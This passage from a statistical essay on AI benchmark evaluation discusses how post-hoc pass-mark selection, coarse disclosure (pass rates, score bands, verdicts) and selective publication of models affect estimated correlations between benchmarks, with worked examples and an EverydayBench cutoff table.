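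The cutoff chosen for a depression questionnaire can vary widely by chance. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, describe an earlier study that drew 1,000 random samples from the records of 13,255 people and picked the best cutoff in each. With 100 people per sample, the best cutoff ranged from 5 to 17. With 1,000 people per sample, it ranged from 8 to 13. The smaller samples also overestimated the share of depressed people that the questionnaire detects by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 1 point in the larger samples. Levis and colleagues repeated the exercise for a different questionnaire, with data on 44,503 people, and again found that the selected cutoffs exaggerated accuracy, though less so in larger samples.

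Selective publication can have a similar effect even if nobody recommends a particular cutoff. Levis and others compared published results with the complete data from 13 studies (abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, 2016). Eleven of the studies had published results for the standard cutoff, but only three to six did for any other. The published results and the complete data gave similar estimates of how many cases the questionnaire detects at the standard cutoff, but the estimates differed by 5 to 15% at the other cutoffs.

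None of these numbers carries over directly to AI benchmarks. The 40% figure applies to one cutpoint and a particular kind of test, whereas an evaluator comparing two benchmarks can move two pass marks and so has more combinations to choose from. But the mechanism is the same, and pools of AI models are often smaller than the samples in which the medical researchers found serious errors.

The simplest remedy is to fix the pass marks before anyone looks at the scores. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, considered this the key difference between acceptable ways of grouping patients and the method he was criticising. The evaluator can also fix a rule in advance instead of a number. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* (2012) notes that splitting at the median, or at another percentile chosen beforehand, doesn't introduce bias. The evaluator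 needs the scores to find the median, but uses each test's scores separately, so the choice can't depend on how the two tests are related.

A percentile is a poor way to decide which models are safe, though, and a number fixed in advance may leave too few models on one side of it. If an evaluator commits to a mark of 80% and only two models reach it, the correlation is almost impossible to estimate, even though the choice was honest. It therefore makes sense to fix several marks in advance and report the results for all of them. This shows readers whether the answer depends on the mark and gives them more information about the distribution of the scores (see the next section).

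If an evaluator picked a pass mark by looking at the results, Altman insists on correcting the p-value. A crude method is to divide the 5% risk of error by the number of pairs of marks the evaluator tried, as Pollanen does for a shortlist of release gates. With ten pairs, each result would need a p-value below 0.005. The correction only works if the evaluator reports how many pairs they tried.

### Stable rankings on EverydayBench

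One recent benchmark, *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published results for several cutoffs. It gave AI agents 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products. A language model scored each part of the result from 1 to 5, and a run passed if its overall score was at least 85% and no part scored below 3. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results with other cutoffs for 19 configurations, each a combination of a language model, the software that runs it as an agent and usually a setting for reasoning effort.

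| Cutoff for the overall score | Runs that pass | Rank correlation with the ranking at 85% | Configurations that pass at least half of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.86% | 0.974 | 11 |
| 80% | 44.09% | 0.979 | 7 |
| 85% | 31.72% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 18.39% | 0.942 | 0 |
| 95% | 7.38% | 0.868 | 0 |

The share of runs that passed fell by a factor of seven from the lowest cutoff to the highest, but the ranking of the configurations changed much less. Dropping the rule about the lowest-scoring part made little difference, raising the overall pass rate at the 85% cutoff from 31.72% to 32.06%.

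This agreement is reassuring for someone who wants to know which agents are better, but some of it is to be expected. All five rankings use the same 1,463 runs, and a run that reaches 90% has also reached 85%, so a lucky run can help an agent at several cutoffs. The configurations also differ so much in ability that almost any cutoff ranks the strongest above the weakest. Among the five with the highest pass rates at 85%, the rank correlation between the 85% and 95% rankings is only 0.41. Those five passed between 8 and 12 tasks at 95%, so a few tasks decide their order.

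The correlation between two benchmarks can change a lot even when each benchmark's ranking is fairly stable. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, after subtracting each list's average. A correlation of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and one of 0.868 is about 30 degrees. Suppose a second benchmark's ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with this one at the usual cutoffs, and stricter cutoffs change both rankings as much as the 95% cutoff changed this one, so that each has a correlation of 0.868 with its old version. Each ranking could turn about 30 degrees towards the other or away from it. The angle between them could then be anything from about 0 to 120 degrees, and the correlation anything from about 1 to −0.5. Even if each ranking had a correlation of 0.942 with its old version, the range would be roughly −0.2 to 0.9. The extremes of these ranges are unlikely.

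Correlations between verdicts are even less stable. An evaluator who approved every configuration that passed at least half of the tasks would approve 11 of the 19 at a cutoff of 75%, two at 85% and none at 90%. At 75%, an outsider could roughly estimate the correlation with another test. At 85%, a single configuration could determine the estimate, and at 90% no estimate would be possible because every verdict would be the same.

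The ranking also doesn't show which tasks an agent passed. At the 95% cutoff, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are tied because each passed nine of the 77 tasks. The phi between any two of these agents' verdicts across tasks could range from 1, if they passed the same nine tasks, to −0.13, if they passed none in common. Phi can't be lower than −0.13 at such low pass rates.

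## What publishing more than the verdict would add

An evaluator can publish less than the two-by-two table in the running example, such as each test's pass rate alone. It can also publish more, such as score bands or the raw scores on one test. Each extra piece of data rules out some correlations that were possible before.

### Pass rates alone

Suppose the evaluator says only that half of the 300 models passed each test. An outsider then doesn't even know the two-by-two table. Only the Fréchet bounds, which appeared earlier as limits on the copula, restrict the share of models that passed both tests:

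$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2-1)\;\le\; p_{11}\;\le\;\min(p_1,p_2).$$

If half the models pass each test, the joint pass rate can be anything from 0 to 50%, so between 0 and 150 models passed both. Phi and the tetrachoric correlation can each take any value from −1 to 1.

Higher pass rates narrow the range of possible joint pass rates, but not the range of possible tetrachoric correlations. If 90% of models pass one test and 80% pass the other, between 70% and 80% pass both. That may be precise enough for someone who wants to know how many models pass both tests. But 70% corresponds to a tetrachoric correlation of −1 and 80% to one of 1, so the correlation could still be anywhere from −1 to 1.

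Publishing separate pass rates for different groups of models can help more. Suppose half of the 300 models are large and half are small, and that 80% of the large models and 20% of the small ones pass each test. Then 120 of the 150 large models pass each test, so between 90 and 120 of them pass both. At most 30 small models pass both. In total, between 90 and 150 models pass both tests, so phi is at least 0.2 and the tetrachoric correlation is at least 0.31. The evaluator has shown that the verdicts are positively related without revealing any single model's result. But the relationship may be entirely due to size, since the verdicts could still be negatively related within each group.

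If the evaluator publishes each model's two verdicts together, outsiders can count the models in each of the four cells and calculate the range given earlier for the rank correlation, −0.56 to 0.94. If the evaluator also publishes the models' names, outsiders can see how many come from the same developer and add verdicts from other evaluators.

### Score bands

The previous section recommended reporting results at several pass marks. Three marks on each test put every model into one of four bands. Suppose the evaluator in the running example sets the marks so that each band contains 75 models, and publishes this table:

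| First test | Second: bottom band | Second: lower middle | Second: upper middle | Second: top band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom band | 36 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| Lower middle | 21 | 22 | 19 | 13 |
| Upper middle | 13 | 19 | 22 | 21 |
| Top band | 5 | 13 | 21 | 36 |

These invented counts are close to what a normal copula with a correlation of 0.5 would give. Merging the bands in pairs gives the original two-by-two table.

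To find the highest possible rank correlation, we order the models inside each band of one test by their band on the other, and give models in the same cell the same order on both tests. To find the lowest, we reverse the order by band and give models in the same cell opposite orders on the two tests. The rank correlation must be between −0.02 and 0.80, a range just over half as wide as the one from verdicts alone. Ten equal bands would narrow it to roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

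Bands can also show patterns that a table at the median pass marks hides. With the Clayton copula from the section on checking normality, about 43 models would be in the bottom band on both tests and 30 in the top band on both, whereas a normal copula would put 36 in each. Chance could easily produce this difference in a pool of 300 models, but the same proportional difference in a pool of several thousand would be strong evidence against a normal copula.

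Moss and Grønneberg are less optimistic about grades, since their intervals stayed wide even with ten grades on each test. One reason is that their categories were unequal in size, because they modelled them on the answers to two questions in a personality questionnaire. The order of the cases within each category is unknown, and the uncertainty this adds grows roughly with the square of the category's share of the cases. A category with 40% of the cases therefore adds about 16 times as much uncertainty as one with 10%.

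They also proved that, when the distribution of each score is known, the interval shrinks to the true correlation as the largest category on each variable becomes small. Adding categories isn't enough by itself. If the lowest band on a benchmark always contains 40% of the models, splitting the other bands ever more finely won't determine the correlation exactly.

Their real data came from the questionnaire for which they had rejected joint normality. Each question had six possible answers. Assuming only that each underlying score was normally distributed, they couldn't determine even the sign of the correlation for most pairs of questions, including many pairs meant to measure the same trait. The exception was the neuroticism questions, where most of the correlations between them had to be positive. An evaluator who publishes six grades instead of pass or fail may therefore still leave outsiders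 unsure whether two tests are positively related.

### Raw scores on one test

Sometimes one evaluator publishes raw scores and another publishes only verdicts on the same models. If the raw scores and the latent scores behind the verdicts are jointly normal, we can estimate their correlation, which is called biserial if the second test has two outcomes and polyserial if it has more. Geneticists have the same problem when they mix measurements with diagnoses, and *Identifying Pleiotropic Genes in Genome-Wide Association Studies for Multivariate Phenotypes* lists a suitable coefficient for each combination.

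A simple way to calculate the biserial correlation is to compare the average first score of the models that passed the second test, $M_1$, with the average of those that failed it, $M_0$. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the first scores, and $p$ and $k$ are the pass rate and normal threshold of the second test, the estimate is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{M_1-M_0}{s}\times\frac{p(1-p)}{\varphi(k)}.$$

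In the running example, $p$ is 0.5 and $\varphi(k)$ is 0.399. If the models that passed the second test scored 0.80 standard deviations higher on the first than the models that failed, the biserial correlation is 0.5. Correlating scores on the first test with verdicts on the second, coded 1 and 0, would give only 0.40.

*latentcor* (2021), which presents a software package for mixed types of data, simulated data in which one variable was continuous and the other had three bands. The ordinary Pearson correlations were clearly biased, while the estimated latent correlations matched the true ones. The simulation doesn't show what happens when the model's assumptions are false. Welz cites earlier work in which polyserial estimates could be too low when the hidden variable had an exponential distribution or a t-distribution.

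If the normality assumption holds, the extra scores make the estimate more precise. For 300 models and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.074 with two sets of verdicts, about 0.058 with one set of scores and one of verdicts, and 0.043 with two sets of scores.

The bigger benefit may be that outsiders can check some of the assumptions. Nobody can tell from verdicts alone whether the scores are normal or merely have a normal copula, but the two models differ once some of the variables are continuous, as *High Dimensional Semiparametric Latent Graphical Model for Mixed Data* (2014) points out. An outsider can look at the distribution of the published scores and, if it isn't normal, convert the ranks to a normal scale and assume only a normal copula.

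The published scores also show how the chance of passing the second test changes with the first score. Under joint normality it is

$$P(\text{pass second}\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho x-k}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

where $x$ is the first score in standard deviations from the average. In the running example, 72% of models one standard deviation above average should pass the second test, and 88% of those two standard deviations above. In Yule's X-shaped example, the chance would be 67% for every model above average. Verdicts at the median could never distinguish between these two cases, but the scores on one test can. They also correct the estimate here, because the biserial formula gives 1/3, the true correlation in the X-shaped example, where the tetrachoric correlation gave 0.5.

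Without an assumption about the copula, the range of possible correlations is still wide. *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Binary Data* worked out the bounds when one test has scores and the other has only a verdict, and Moss and Grønneberg extended them to several categories in place of the verdict. In their example, where the scores are normal, the true correlation is 0.35, and the test with hidden scores has four categories, the correlation could be anything from about −0.01 to 0.61. They also showed that splitting only one test into more and more categories leads to these same bounds, so complete detail on one test can't make up for coarse results on the other.

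The ranges below are for the running example, assuming the evaluator's published data follow a normal copula with a correlation of 0.5. The outsider doesn't assume this when calculating each range.

| What the evaluator publishes | Possible rank correlations |
|---|---|
| Only the two pass rates | −1 to 1 |
| Both verdicts for each model | −0.56 to 0.94 |
| Scores on one test, verdicts on the other | −0.11 to 0.80 |
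| Four equal bands on each test | −0.02 to 0.80 |
| Scores on both tests | 0.48 |

Four bands on each test are slightly more informative here than all the scores on one test. So an evaluator that wants to disclose as little as possible should add some detail on both tests before giving complete detail on one.

With raw scores on both tests, anyone could calculate the Pearson and rank correlations directly and would have no reason to use a tetrachoric correlation. Measurement error in the scores would still affect these correlations. With results for individual tasks, outsiders could also estimate each test's reliability, for instance by comparing scores on two halves of the test, and use it to estimate the correlation between the underlying abilities.

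### Probabilities behind individual answers

On a multiple-choice test, a language model assigns a probability to each answer option, but many evaluators record only whether the chosen option was correct. Takayama and Shimizu developed a method that combines probabilities from some models with right-or-wrong answers from others to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination.

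Let $\mu$ be the expected result for a particular model and question according to a logistic item response model. The result $q$ is either 0 or 1, or the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Each result contributes

$$q\log\mu+(1-q)\log(1-\mu)$$

to a total, and the method chooses the abilities and question parameters that make the total as large as possible. For right-or-wrong answers, this is ordinary maximum likelihood. For probabilities it isn't a true likelihood, but the estimates only require $\mu$ to be correct on average, so nobody has to specify how the probabilities are distributed. This is why the method is called fractional-response estimation.

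If probabilities and right-or-wrong answers have the same expected value $\mu$, the probabilities are at least as precise. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the variance of the probability $q$ can't exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$, the variance of a right-or-wrong answer. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu that began with right-or-wrong answers from 100 models, adding probabilities from 50 more models improved the question parameters slightly more than adding right-or-wrong answers from another 100. But when the simulations began with probabilities from 100 models, adding right-or-wrong answers at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier data equal weight.

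They then applied the method to MMLU, which has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They had probabilities for 6,465 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, right-or-wrong answers for 57 models from the HELM leaderboard, and both for another 22. The main gain was that the method placed models with only right-or-wrong results, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3, on the same scale as the thousands of others.

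For the 22 models in both sources, probabilities gave much more precise ability estimates than right-or-wrong answers. On professional law, for example, the typical standard error was 0.031 with probabilities and 0.084 with right-or-wrong answers, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so matching the probabilities would take about seven times as many right-or-wrong answers. Across all subjects, the standard error was 0.175 when the two sources were combined and 0.126 with the probabilities alone.

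The same models also tended to get higher ability estimates from HELM than from the other leaderboard. HELM runs models at a temperature of 0, so a model picks its most probable option. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 70% therefore scores 1 on HELM but 0.7 on the other leaderboard. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into right-or-wrong answers by choosing the most probable option, average accuracy came much closer to HELM's. The difference in format probably explains much of the gap, though the leaderboards also used different prompts.

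The format also affects correlations. Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 questions that all depended on a single ability and calculated how much of the variation the strongest component explained. The component explained 100% with exact probabilities, because every question ranked the models in the same order. It explained 49% with right-or-wrong answers and tetrachoric correlations, because chance affected each answer separately, and 99% with half of the models in each format. A published probability is therefore not the latent score behind a right-or-wrong answer, and the two can have very different correlations. An evaluator who releases a continuous score should say whether it is the score they compared with the pass mark.

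### Models missing from the results

All these methods assume that the published models are a fair sample of the population, or at least that nobody left models out because of their results. Suppose the evaluator in the running example publishes only the models that passed at least one test. The published table has 100 models that passed both, 50 that passed only the first, 50 that passed only the second, and none that failed both. Leaving out the models that failed both changes phi from 1/3 to −1/3 and the tetrachoric correlation from 0.5 to −1, because every published model that failed one test passed the other.

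Less extreme selection also distorts the estimates. If the evaluator leaves out only half of the models that failed both tests, phi is 0.17 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.26. If it publishes results only for models that passed the first test, neither correlation can be calculated, because all the published models have the same verdict on that test.

Leaving out models with bad results doesn't always distort the relationship this much. Let $r_{11}$, $r_{10}$, $r_{01}$ and $r_{00}$ be the shares of models published from the four cells. Selection multiplies the odds ratio by

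$$\frac{r_{11}\,r_{00}}{r_{10}\,r_{01}}.$$

If each failure independently halves a model's chance of being published, the shares are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and this factor is 1. The published table then contains 100, 25, 25 and 25 models. The odds ratio is still 4, and the tetrachoric correlation is almost unchanged at 0.48. The serious errors come from selection that depends on the combination of verdicts, for example when a developer announces a model only if it has passed at least one benchmark.

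Just stating how many models were tested would help. If readers know that the table lists 200 of the 300 models tested, they can calculate phi for every possible set of results for the other 100. Phi for all 300 could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.33. That range is wide, but it at least shows that the published value of −0.33 shouldn't be taken at face value. A list of all the models tested, fixed before the results were known, would be better still.

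### Verdicts that rest on judgement

A developer often publishes a system card, a document describing a new model and its safety tests. Suppose the developer reports only that the model is below its thresholds for dangerous capability in hacking and biology. This puts one model in one cell of a two-by-two table. We can't estimate the correlation between the two capabilities from this, because a correlation describes how results vary across models.

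A table compiled from many such cards might not be meaningful. The developer may have changed its thresholds or tests between models, or tested some models with safeguards and others without. The cards also cover only the models that the developer chose to describe, which again creates a selection problem.

There may also be no single score or pass mark behind such a verdict. Experts may have judged the model from many tests, interviews with specialists and its behaviour in trials. They may also have assigned it a higher risk level as a precaution because they couldn't rule out a danger. There could still be a continuous latent score, such as how worried the experts were, but then two verdicts might be correlated because the same cautious people made both, even if the capabilities were unrelated. A tetrachoric correlation between these verdicts would describe the experts' judgements as well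 as the models.

In such cases, a developer's report would be more useful if it included the tests and their results, how much weight the experts gave them, and how often the experts disagreed. A raw score on any single test wouldn't explain the verdict.

### Reasons for withholding scores

Evaluators can have good reasons to publish less. Criminals might use exact scores on a test of dangerous capabilities to find the model that would help them most. If developers can submit models repeatedly, exact scores also help them tune a model to the test, even if they never see the questions. Each submission gives them at most one bit of information if the result is pass or fail, two bits if it is one of four bands, and about 5.7 bits if it is a score out of 50.

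These reasons are much stronger for some data than for others. Publishing the questions would let developers train on them, but publishing a model's total score doesn't reveal any questions. Security concerns may apply to only a few of the most capable models, in which case an evaluator could put the top tenth of models on each test in a single band and publish exact scores for the rest. That would leave the rank correlation uncertain by only a few hundredths. The Pearson correlation could be less certain, because a few models far ahead of the rest can change it a lot.

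Alternatively, the evaluator can calculate the correlation and publish only the result. This avoids having to assume that scores are normally distributed or report a wide range, and readers can learn very little about any one model from a single number for a large pool. The evaluator should say whether it is a Pearson or a rank correlation, which models it covers, and how uncertain it is. For planning a release gate, the evaluator should calculate separate correlations for acceptable and unacceptable models if it has reliable labels.

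Summary statistics can still leak individual scores if the evaluator updates them too often. Anyone who knows the average of 300 scores and the average after one more model is added can work out the new model's score exactly. Adding models in batches makes this harder.

Outsiders also have to trust the evaluator's calculation and its choice of models. I think this is a smaller problem than guessing the distribution of scores that the evaluator already has, particularly if an independent auditor can repeat the calculation on the confidential data. If no auditor is available, publishing four score bands for each test is a reasonable compromise, because outsiders can then calculate a range and check the assumption of normality themselves.
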